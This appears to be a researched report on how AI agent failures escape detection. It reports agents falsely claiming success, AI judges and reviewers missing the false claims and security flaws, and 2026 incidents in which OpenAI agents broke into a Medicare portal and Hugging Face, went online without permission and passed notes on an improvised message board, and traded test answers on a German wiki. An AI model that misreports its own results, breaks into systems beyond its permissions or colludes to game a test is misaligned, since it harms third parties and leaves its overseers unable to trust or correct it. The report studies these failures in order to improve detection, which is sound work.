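Agents falsely claimed success in three-quarters of the failed runs that Advani counted, not of all failures. Advani left out runs that stopped without writing a status, which would have lowered the share. Advani also left out two agent designs that write "success" whenever they finish, since their status carries no information. Including them would probably have raised the share. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, all several generations old. The tau2-bench figures are a better guide to recent models, though the models tested there have successors too.

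In the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of things, only 3% of failures were false successes. This fits the idea that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the result, but it is only one setting with 15 cases, and it also differs from the other two settings in other ways.

#### Why AI judges missed it

A common safeguard is to have a second language model read the agent's record and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried five judges, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with several sets of instructions. The score was the probability that a judge would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best score on tau2-bench was 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agent didn't have, did not improve on that.

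The judges seem to have relied on how finished the work sounded. They rated conversations with phrases such as "has been successfully cancelled" as more complete, whether or not anything had been cancelled. They even tended to rate agents that admitted failure as less successful than agents that falsely claimed success. AppWorld had no closing messages to mislead the judges, but they treated long sequences of actions as a sign of completion. Many of the false successes were long sequences of repeated lookups that changed nothing. The best judge on AppWorld scored 0.54.

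A much simpler program did better, scoring 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. It counted words and phrases, or types of action, and learned which ones went with false success. If people reviewed only the 10% of tau2-bench conversations that the program rated most suspicious, they would see 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% if they used the best AI judge. Half of the conversations the program flagged would be false alarms.

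However, the program has to learn from labelled examples, and it scored only about 0.69 when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. A company starting to use agents for a new kind of work would therefore need another way to find its first several dozen false successes. Newer judges may also have narrowed the gap, since all five of those tested are now old.

### Damage to documents

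An agent can also do what the user asked and damage something else in the same file. This damage is hard to measure because someone would normally have to prepare a correct version of every edited document for comparison. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids that step by giving models edits that can be undone. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields of work.

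One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model first splits the ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges those files back into one ledger in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so any difference is an error the model introduced. The researchers chained ten such round trips, so each document went through 20 edits.

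Each field had its own scoring program, because simply comparing the text would give misleading scores. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 ruins a recipe, even though it alters fewer characters than rewriting the amount as 0.2 kilograms, which is harmless. Asking GPT-5.4 to compare the two versions of a text could not replace these programs, because its ratings explained at most a quarter of the variation in their detailed scores.

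All 19 models damaged the documents. The three best still lost about 25% on average by the end:

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of the damage came from round trips in which the score dropped by at least ten points at once, with near-perfect round trips in between. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38% of the documents had at least one such drop and the rest had none. By comparison, a 25% loss spread evenly over 20 edits would be about 1.4% per edit. Because the damage is concentrated, anyone who stops checking after a few flawless edits can miss it.

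The kind of damage changed as models improved. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a user might notice because the file is shorter. The damage from the strongest models was mostly content that was still there but wrong.

GPT-5.4's final score fell from 71.5% to 68.3% when it could read and write files and run code, though the set-up was basic and a better one might have helped. Models did worse on longer documents. Most models did well only on Python code, where 17 of the 19 finished with essentially no loss.

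These models date from early 2026 or before, and the 25% probably overstates the damage that the best current ones would do. OpenAI's models had improved from 14.7% to 71.5% on the same benchmark in 16 months. Later results on a related task also suggest improvement, but they can't update the 25% because they measure the share of separate tasks done correctly, not the damage that builds up over many edits. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.1 Sol completed 87.86% of the tasks in SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet work, which means it still failed about one in eight. Adding a separate component, Jev, to verify the work lowered Sol's success rate to 81.07%. In one case, Jev rejected cells that were blank on purpose. Verification lowered the success rate of five of the six models tested on these tasks, so an extra check can introduce errors of its own.

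DELEGATE-52 is also a simulation in which nobody read the documents between edits. A real accountant might open the ledger after the third edit and notice an error in a column. But the researchers found the damage by automatically comparing each document with its original, and a real accountant would have no original to use this way.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers are better protected against agent errors than most people who delegate work to agents, because they write tests, which are small programs that run the code and check that it does what it should. But a test checks only the behaviour its author thought of, so code can have every requested feature and still contain a flaw that lets an intruder in.

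*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent frameworks, the software that organises a model's work into steps or roles, on 150 security-related Python tasks. In 252 of the 1,030 runs with valid output, the code passed the available functional checks but a security scanner or a risk-scoring formula flagged it. Manual review confirmed 170 of these as silent failures, about one in six valid runs.

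In one task, an agent had to secure a program that built a command from user input and ran it, which let attackers enter commands of their own. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but did not change how the program built and ran the command. The tests passed because they used only harmless input.

In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a protection that the task required, and in 52 it introduced a new weakness. In the other 36, it added a defence that an attacker could get around. These 36 cases scored highest on the researchers' estimate of how easy the code was to exploit. A human reviewer who sees a defence may also assume that the problem has already been dealt with.

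Four of the frameworks divided the work among several agents, often including a reviewer. In the confirmed cases, the reviewer rarely flagged the weakness. One planning agent omitted the requirement that users be able to open files only in a certain folder. The coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewer checked that the code worked and approved it. Reviewers may have missed weaknesses partly because all the roles ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini, so the reviews were not very independent. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks produced the same type of weakness, and these made up 107 of the 170 cases.

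The choice of model is also the main reason for caution. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and stronger ones may write safer code and review it better. Even for GPT-4o mini, one in six is not the rate to expect in ordinary use, because the researchers chose later tasks partly to fill gaps in their classification. It could also be too low for these tasks, since they reviewed by hand only what the automatic tools had flagged. The limit of the tests probably carries over to newer models, since passing them doesn't rule out a weakness that none of them tries to exploit.

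### One wrong figure in a supplier ledger

These experiments mostly end when the agent finishes its task, but in a company, other people and agents then use the result. A made-up example shows what can happen next.

A wholesaler buys 5,000 cases of olive oil for $48,000, or $9.60 a case. In March, an agent checks the quantities in the supplier ledger against the delivery records. It queries the delivery system for the number of cases that arrived on this order but gets the name of the order filter slightly wrong. The system ignores the filter, includes another order of 1,000 cases, and returns 6,000 with a success code. The agent changes 5,000 to 6,000 in the ledger and reports that the quantities now match.

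The error does not change the amount paid, so the books balance, the supplier receives the full $48,000, and the bank's list of payments agrees with the ledger. The outside parties who might catch a wrong payment therefore see no discrepancy.

Three reports then use the figure. The March cost report divides $48,000 by 6,000 to get a cost of $8.00 a case. The April margin report subtracts that from the $12 selling price and shows a profit of $4.00 a case, when the real profit is $2.40. In September, the next year's budget multiplies $4.00 by planned sales of 40,000 cases.

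| Where the error is | What it shows | Correct figure | Who could notice | What they might suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger, March | 6,000 cases | 5,000 cases | An employee who compares the agent's change with the delivery note | A wrong entry |
| Cost report, March | $8.00 a case | $9.60 a case | The buyer who agreed the price | A discount |
| Margin report, April | $4.00 profit a case | $2.40 | A sales manager who knows the usual margin | A good month |
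| Budget, September | $160,000 profit | $96,000 | The finance director, once real profits fall short | Weak sales |

Warehouse staff could also catch the error. At a stock count in June, they find 1,000 fewer cases than the records show. This is the clearest sign anyone gets, but it is misleading. Staff will probably suspect theft, breakage or a short delivery, and may write off the missing cases, which corrects the stock record but leaves the cost per case wrong.

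In March, checking the delivery note would reveal the error. By September, the finance director faces a $64,000 gap, a number that appears in none of the earlier documents. The error began as 1,000 extra cases, became an error of $1.60 a case, and was then multiplied by the number of cases in the budget. There are also more figures to check. If each report combines 20 figures, the budget depends on 20 figures from the margin report, up to 400 from cost reports and up to 8,000 from ledgers. An accountant would not check them all, and would need some reason to trace the olive oil figures.

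Agents that write the reports could make this harder, because one agent may pass a figure to the next without the evidence behind it. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compared a single agent that searched the web with arrangements in which a main agent delegated the search to another. When a website refused access to a page, the single agent still answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 52–54% under the delegated arrangements. The main agent saw only the other agent's final response, not the failed visit, which may explain part of the difference. The website in that study returned an error, but the olive oil query returned a success code, so even an agent that received the complete record would find no error message in it.

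Logs would help the finance director, if they still exist in September. The ledger's history might show that the agent changed 5,000 to 6,000, and the agent's log might contain the query with the wrong filter name. But the log would also show that the query succeeded, so somebody would have to know the right name to notice the error. Sometimes the log is false. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a shared workspace that reported success to its users even though the step that should have set their permissions had failed. The audit record showed a grant of authority that never took effect, so an investigator relying on it would have ruled out the real cause.

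Finding the wrong figure does not undo the decisions people based on it. Suppose that in April the sales manager used the margin report to approve a promotion at $9.50 a case. On paper each case earned $1.50, but the company was actually losing 10 cents. Correcting the ledger in September would not recover that money or change the $8.00 already copied into other spreadsheets. If the finance director only lowers the budget to match actual profits, the ledger will still show 6,000 the next time an agent reads it.

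## How late agent incidents were found, and by whom

The wholesaler whose ledger held a wrong figure from March to September was an invented example. Three incidents from 2026 have real dates, and all of them involved agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was training or testing, not products that customers were using.

Each case has a detection lag, from the incident to its discovery, and a disclosure lag, from the discovery until whoever made it tells the people affected or the authorities. Cruise had photographs of the scene within hours of its crash, so almost all of the delay was in disclosure. Agent incidents can go undetected for much longer.

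### The Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and publishes statistics about it through an online portal. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. In Australian time, the wait breaks down like this:

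| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | OpenAI, whose email sat unread at Services Australia |
| 11 to 24 September | 13 days | OpenAI, Services Australia and, later, the rest of the government |

The detection lag was about 54 days and the disclosure lag about 29. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, so the team may have found it slightly earlier. In US time, the agent got in on 18 June and the email went out on 9 September, each a day earlier than the Australian date. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives 84 days between the two events instead of 83 because it combines the US date of the first with the Australian date of the second.

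OpenAI found the Medicare break-in while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It began that review after the Hugging Face breach described below. If the Hugging Face breach had gone unnoticed, the Medicare break-in might have stayed hidden much longer.

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Services Australia did not confirm until 15 September that the portal had a weakness. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September. The released messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach first, so the government caused some of the delay in telling the public. But an agency does have a reason to fix a weakness before publicizing it.

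Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to notify the government and called the way it did so unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not told the government sooner because it had not known (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*). That explains the first 54 days of the delay but not the next 29. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that the company had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but now accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings earlier.

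Albanese and OpenAI also described the break-in differently in public. Albanese said the agent had reached non-public files and written files to an internal server. OpenAI's statement to the press mentioned aggregate health statistics and internal file names. But OpenAI had already acknowledged in an email to Services Australia that the agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file, which is closer to Albanese's account. Neither side has found evidence that the agent reached personal information. Albanese said the agent may also have reached three other government systems.

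### The German wiki

In the second incident, a bystander who moderated DseWiki noticed the agents' posts early. DseWiki is a mostly dormant German-language wiki about programming that anyone can edit, and the agents were using it to swap answers to a timed test. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates their first posts to 24 May. The moderator found the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. The agents kept posting and made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, while the moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order. The posting stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

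The moderator noticed the problem within nine days, but the public did not learn where the posts came from for another 94 days. On 4 September, Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers published a report linking the posts to OpenAI. They had started looking for traces of AI agents after the Hugging Face attack.

Some of the clues had been visible to anyone. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OAIResearchMar26. But anyone can choose any username on an open wiki, so the names proved little, and a moderator clearing thousands of junk pages has no particular reason to find out who is behind them.

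It is unclear when OpenAI found out. The posting stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from web addresses linked to the company, and the researchers inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, the detection lag was 29 days and the disclosure lag was 74 days. But the July burst is somewhat hard to reconcile with a deliberate shutdown, and the posting may have stopped because a training run ended. Unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks" before it became public. "Weeks" could mean June, but if the sources meant August, more of the delay was in detection and less in disclosure.

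Nolan writes that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, and did not say when the company had learned of it. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, and argued that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing this kind of event. The European Commission said it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not give the date.

More sites turned up within days. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding places where agents had gathered. One of the original researchers told Fortune (2026) that the new finds suggested agents were active before and after the period their report covered. According to a news story carried by Euronext, software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff found traces on at least 10 sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23 previously unreported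 ones. Von Arx said, "We have no idea how much is out there."

The same story quotes Helmut Leitner, a retired developer who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis. He said that OpenAI, whose agents had made the posts, had still not contacted him more than three months after the first ones appeared.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, caught the third incident itself. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests it noticed on about the first day. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had gone to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that the company did not know whose agent it was.

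OpenAI took longer to understand what had happened, although its employees had been seeing signs of trouble since May. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the dates:

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they made of it |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents passing notes on an improvised message board and going online without permission | The leaders of incident response did not grasp the board's significance even in early July |
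| 27 June | An alert about suspicious traffic inside the research network | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert after agents had overloaded a shared server, then signs that they had taken control of it | Staff took the server offline and tightened access, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
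| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated, but saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored | Staff realised that the agents had probably attacked Hugging Face |

OpenAI detected the intrusion nine days after it began. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July, at most a day later. By then, 55 days had passed since its staff first saw agents misusing the message board.

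Each early sign had a fairly harmless explanation. Agents in a cybersecurity test are supposed to attack things, so an alert about an apparent attack may have looked like a sign that the test was working. The people who handled the alert on 27 June knew about the message board, but a week later the leaders of incident response had still not learned of its importance.

OpenAI concedes that, with the benefit of hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight makes the failure look simpler than it was, because the timeline includes the alerts that turned out to matter and leaves out any that staff rightly dismissed in the same weeks. It is hard to judge how careless the 27 June decision was without knowing how many alerts were rightly dismissed. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to excuse, because by then responders knew that agents had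 taken over a server.

The final discovery depended partly on luck. The alert of 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, which the technical report treats as a separate chain of events from the attack on Hugging Face. While following it up, OpenAI staff found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after a break-in to its systems. Until that exchange, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, and OpenAI had the attacker's files but did not know whom the agents had attacked.

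In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack on its side. Both can be true, since each company saw the part that happened on its own machines.

In the three incidents, how quickly the victims noticed varied with their resources. A technology company with a security team noticed almost at once, a wiki moderator noticed in nine days, and a government agency noticed nothing in nearly three months. None of them could tell from what they saw whose agent it was. Austin's school district, by contrast, could trace a robotaxi to Waymo by its licence plate.

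Unlike most users of agents, OpenAI had also kept records of its agents' runs and could search them months later. A wholesaler whose logs expire after 30 days could not do a review like the one in August. These incidents were also dramatic, with break-ins and thousands of edits, while small errors in routine work leave much less to find.

### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) is one developer's unusually detailed account of that kind of routine failure. It describes a personal assistant that has run continuously on a single Mac since early March 2026. The assistant has about 40 scheduled jobs, including an evening digest and a nightly search for patterns in the owner's notes, and it sends the results by chat message. By June, it had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks.

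Wu collected every incident between 9 April and 2 June that met three conditions. It had affected the running system, it had gone on for a while with every automated indicator showing green, and Wu had written a full analysis of its causes. There were 22. The shortest silence lasted 13 hours and the longest 60 days. Wu sorted the incidents by how the error had escaped notice:

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
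|---|---|---|
| Someone skipped a step in running the system, or a diagnostic tool was itself blocked | 8 | A new daily job never ran, because nobody had put it on the schedule |
| Software swallowed the error or stripped out its cause | 5 | For two days an alert said only "Bad Gateway", when the real problem was a used-up free quota |
| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in the wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
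| A language model turned the error into plausible text | 4 | A digest reported a crisis that had never happened |
| The live computer behaved differently from the one used for development | 1 | A chat app split long messages at an undocumented length |

The fabricated crisis began with one malformed character in text the assistant had collected. The character caused an error, and a programming mistake then saved the error messages where the system normally kept findings from the owner's notes. A language model looked for themes in these messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (unrelated to the July attack). The owner received it as an ordinary digest. Wu calls this "fail-plausible" because the system turns an internal error into fluent text that looks like normal output.

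During the 60-day silence, the Mac's security settings were blocking backups to an external disk. They were also blocking the tools Wu used to investigate, so those tools returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty results as normal. Wu tested and rejected six explanations before finding the blocked requests in the operating system's log. The 13-hour failure was much easier to notice because the assistant stopped answering the owner's messages.

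Wu concludes that how long a silent failure went unnoticed depended on how far the fault was from anyone who might see it, and hardly at all on how complicated the code was. Finding one typically took ten to a hundred times as long as fixing it.

About 70% of the failures were found because a person read the system's output. The owner might think a digest looked shallow, or notice that yesterday's analysis had not arrived. Ordinary tests caught almost none, which is partly true by definition, because a failure that a test caught at once would not have counted as silent. The 70% figure is more informative, because the remaining checks could still have caught these failures later and mostly did not. Wu found that 67 of those checks had been running empty code for months and reporting success each time.

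Wu also reviewed whether the checks in place before each of the first 15 incidents could have caught it. They would have fully caught none and given a partial warning for two. The checks added afterwards would block at least a good part of the same problem in 13 of the 15. Automated checks were good at detecting known failures, but a person reading the output usually had to notice a new one first. Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the output as an ordinary user would, without doing any programming. A language model also reviews each day's output. It has found real faults, including a fabrication and two bugs in itself, but it once wrongly reported that a complete message had been cut off.

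This result may not carry over to other agents. Wu studied one system with one owner, who reads its messages closely and has a professional interest in its failures. A busy office worker would probably catch a smaller share. Wu and an AI collaborator, Claude, built the system, analysed the incidents and wrote the paper, and no outsider checked how they had classified the failures. The 70% is also approximate and comes from a small sample, about 15 of 22 incidents.

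The bigger limitation is that the collection contains only failures that somebody eventually found. Wu acknowledges that it omits any still silent in June, so the true range of silences may extend well past 60 days. The system had also been running for only about 100 days when Wu stopped counting, so a mistake that takes six months to surface, like the one in the wholesaler's ledger, could not have appeared. The 70% therefore doesn't show what share of all silent failures people notice. People notice output that looks odd or fails to arrive, so they tend to miss a wrong number in a tidy report.

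### People and monitors in larger services

A large company with professional monitoring has a similar gap, though a smaller one. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people, not automated monitors, detected 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. The AI services' monitors also raised more false alarms, 11.0% against 3.8%. Incidents in the AI services took about 70% longer to bring under control. Many went to the wrong team first, which the study attributes to people having reported them.

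These were failures of the services that run AI models, not mistakes by agents. Half of the incidents were slowdowns or similar losses of performance, and more than a third were failed deployments, both of which are relatively easy to notice. Only 14.5% involved invalid results from a model, the category closest to an agent reporting a wrong figure. Since people had to report more than a third of all these incidents, they would probably have to report a larger share of wrong answers. However, the study is more than a year old, and monitoring may have improved.

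Relying on people to detect incidents works only if the person who sees the problem can recognise it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the companies running an AI system may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, which leaves only the people affected to detect them. Those people may have little evidence of what happened, as an Australian case shows. On 10 August, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list, according to a notice by the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency (ASD (2026)). The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. The other customer would have seen only that their place was gone, and would more likely have blamed the gym's website than another customer's AI assistant.

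## What late and missed detection does to counts and to learning

A count of agent incidents will include the wrong figure in the wholesaler's ledger only once somebody finds it, and it may never include the gym customer's lost place. A simple model shows how much harm a count can miss, and why it misses more when use of agents is growing.

### How much of the harm is visible

Let p be the chance that anyone ever detects a given harm, and T the mean detection lag, in months, for detected harms. Assume that the lag is exponentially distributed, so a detectable harm that has been hidden for a year is as likely to come to light this month as one that happened last week. Let harm grow with use at a steady rate g per month.

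Call all the harm so far H. People have already detected part of it, D. Another part, U, will come to light but hasn't yet. Together these make up the detectable share:

D + U = pH

Each month, U/T of the hidden harms come to light. Since everything in the model grows at the rate g, the detected total also grows by gD each month. Both expressions describe the month's new detections, so they must be equal:

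U/T = gD, which gives U = gTD

Putting this into the first equation gives D(1 + gT) = pH, so the visible share of all harm so far is

D/H = p / (1 + gT)

Here, p accounts for harm that nobody will ever detect, and gT accounts for harm that nobody has detected yet. Fast growth lowers the detected share because more of the harm is recent.

If use doubles every six months, g is ln 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.116 per month. The values of p and T below are illustrative, not measured.

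| Harm | p | T (months) | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi crashes | 0.95 | 0.1 | 94% |
| Agent harms | 0.3 | 6 | 18% |
| Agent harms, detected faster | 0.3 | 1 | 27% |
| Agent harms, detected twice as often | 0.6 | 6 | 35% |
| Agent harms, all detected eventually | 1 | 6 | 59% |

With the values in the first two rows, 100 known crashes would mean about 106 crashes in all, but 100 known agent harms would mean about 560 harms in all.

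The formula assumes that growth has been steady for much longer than the typical lag. A new product has a lower visible share at first because few of its harms have had time to surface. How the lags are distributed matters less. If every detectable agent harm took exactly six months to surface, the visible share would be 15% instead of 18%.

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows p or T for agents. The incidents found so far understate T, because most harms with long lags have not been detected yet. In the model, the average lag among harms detected so far is T / (1 + gT), so a true average of six months would appear to be three and a half months.

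### A growing problem that seems to shrink

Suppose a company's agents cause 1,000 harms in the first quarter of a year, and the number doubles every six months. As before, people eventually detect 30% of the harms, after six months on average. At the end of December, someone sorts the known incidents by the quarter in which they happened:

| Quarter | Harms | Known by the end of December |
|---|---|---|
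| January to March | 1,000 | 247 |
| April to June | 1,414 | 301 |
| July to September | 2,000 | 314 |
| October to December | 2,828 | 181 |

In the last quarter, harm rose by 41% while known harm fell by 42%. A manager who introduced a new safety measure in September would be tempted to credit it with the drop in known harm.

The lag alone causes this. If people eventually detected every harm, each figure in the last column would be more than three times as large, but the last quarter would still show a fall of 42%. Insurers have the same problem with late claims, so they add an estimate of the missing claims to recent periods. Counting incidents by the date of discovery would avoid the false fall, but it would mix old harms with new ones. If the September measure had worked, its effect would take months to appear in that count.

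Better detection can also make incident counts misleading. A company that starts checking its agents' work more closely will record more incidents, even if the agents are improving. A rising count can therefore mean more harm, more checking or both.

### When there are no reports

If nobody has reported an event in n tasks, the reported rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

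The 3 comes from setting the chance of seeing no reports to 5%. If a share r of tasks leads to a report, the chance of no reports in n independent tasks is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn) when r is small. That chance falls to 5% when rn equals ln 20, or about 3, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one report.

The rule limits only the rate of reported harms. If people detect and report a share p of the harms, the reported rate is p times the true rate, so the limit on the true rate is 3/(np). For an agent that has done 30,000 tasks without a reported harm, the reported rate is below 1 in 10,000. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,000 if p is 0.3, or 1 in 100 if p is 0.01. Some reports may also not have arrived yet. If the number of tasks had been doubling every six months, with the lag used above, the visible share of 18% would replace p and the limit would be about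 1 in 1,800.

The correction for missed crashes is small for robotaxis. If Waymo had reported no crashes of a certain kind over its 33.3 million miles in California from July to September, the reported rate would be below one per 11.1 million miles. If 95% of such crashes were reported (p = 0.95), the true rate would be below one per 10.5 million miles.

p can't be estimated from an absence of reports, because there will be none if the agent makes no errors or if the user doesn't notice them. The calculation also assumes that tasks are independent, and an agent's tasks often aren't. If a fault appears only when the agent closes the books at the end of the year, 30,000 tasks in the spring provide very little evidence about it.

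### Harm that repeats until somebody fixes it

An undetected fault keeps doing damage. If the damage occurs at a steady rate, the total before the fix is the daily rate multiplied by the number of days it takes to detect the harm, trace it, report it and repair the fault.

The billing agent that overcharges 50,000 customers by 30 cents a month takes about $500 a day. Suppose the company needs 300 days to notice, 20 to find the cause and 10 to repair it. The customers lose 330 × $500, or $165,000. Halving the detection lag would save them $75,000, compared with $2,500 for halving the repair time. If the number of customers doubled every six months, the loss would be about $333,000, because most of the overcharging would happen in the later months.

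Robotaxi faults repeat too, since the cars in a fleet run much the same software. The number of times robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin stayed fairly small because few of them meet one in a given week. By contrast, an AI agent that processes invoices can repeat a fault on every invoice it handles.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Capture-recapture, which biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake, can also estimate how many incidents nobody has recorded. It needs two lists of incidents made independently of each other.

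Suppose a company's help desk has recorded 40 agent errors and its auditors have recorded 30, with 12 errors on both lists. The auditors found 12 of the help desk's 40, or 30%. If they found 30% of all errors, their 30 errors imply a total of 100:

N ≈ 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different errors, so about 42 are on neither.

This assumes that every error is equally likely to appear on a given list. In practice, some errors are conspicuous, and both the help desk and the auditors tend to find those. The overlap is then large for a reason that has nothing to do with how thorough the lists are, and the estimate comes out too low. Here is one way the same lists could arise from 300 errors:

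| | Conspicuous errors | Quiet errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 72 | 228 | 300 |
| On the help desk's list | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| On the auditors' list | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| On both lists | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The estimate would still be 100, a third of the true total. The estimate is close to the number of conspicuous errors because almost all the information in the lists is about those errors. An error that neither group could ever notice has no effect on the estimate.

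The method can also overestimate. If the help desk writes "customer charged twice" and the auditors write down an invoice number, nobody may realise that the two entries describe the same error. Missing four of the 12 matches would raise the estimate to 150. But if the matching is careful and the help desk and auditors haven't deliberately divided the work between them, the estimate is better read as a likely minimum.

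### Security flaws in AI-written code

Security flaws in software are a useful real case because researchers already publish them in shared databases. Many have a CVE number from an international catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public tracker that tries to determine which of these flaws AI coding tools introduced. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and an AI writes it.

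The method, which the Vibe Security Radar explains on its website, works backwards from the repair:

1. Collect published advisories about flaws from several databases.
2. Find the change to the code that fixed each flaw.
3. Trace the affected lines to the earlier change that introduced the flaw. Programmers' version-control software keeps a history that makes this possible.
4. Check that earlier change for the signature of an AI tool, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address.
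5. Have a language model examine the flaw and judge whether the AI-written change really caused it.

Between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, the tracker scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 flaws to AI tools, 43 of them critical or high in severity. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix that the tracker could work back from, so 78 out of 46,831, or 0.17%, is not a reliable estimate of the share of security flaws that AI causes. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told The Register in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the count, then 74 confirmed cases, was a lower bound and not a ratio. Zhao said the flaws in the other 50,000 or so advisories had not been shown to be human-written.

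Even where there is a fix, the AI tool may have left no signature. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 security advisories. Its developers rely heavily on vibe coding but have removed most traces of the AI tools, so the tracker could confirm only about 20 cases. From projects like this, Zhao estimated that the true number across open-source software was five to ten times the confirmed count, or roughly 400 to 700. This estimate is an informed guess based partly on an unusual project.

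Signatures also distort comparisons between tools. Anthropic's Claude Code appears most often in the tracker, which Zhao attributes mostly to its always signing its work. GitHub Copilot leaves no trace when it inserts suggestions as a programmer types. Ranking the tools by confirmed flaws would therefore penalise the one that is easiest to trace.

Georgia Tech SSLab calls its numbers "a strict lower bound". "Strict" is slightly too strong, because the project acknowledges that its results may contain errors, and a flaw wrongly blamed on AI would raise the count. But if ten of the 78 were wrongly blamed on AI, the minimum would still be 68, and that correction is small compared with a possible undercount of five to ten times.

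The monthly figures are harder to interpret. The tracker found six AI-linked flaws published in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Use of AI coding tools was growing fast, and Claude Code alone accounted for more than 4% of public changes on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, in February. But the tracker counts a flaw only after somebody has found, published and fixed it, so the March figure probably reflects code from earlier months more than code written in March. People may also have been searching harder.

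Counts of published flaws can also be inflated. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. All 54 still reached the US government's vulnerability database and would have been included in a simple count of CVEs. Georgia Tech's method would probably exclude most such fakes, since an invented flaw has no real fix to trace.

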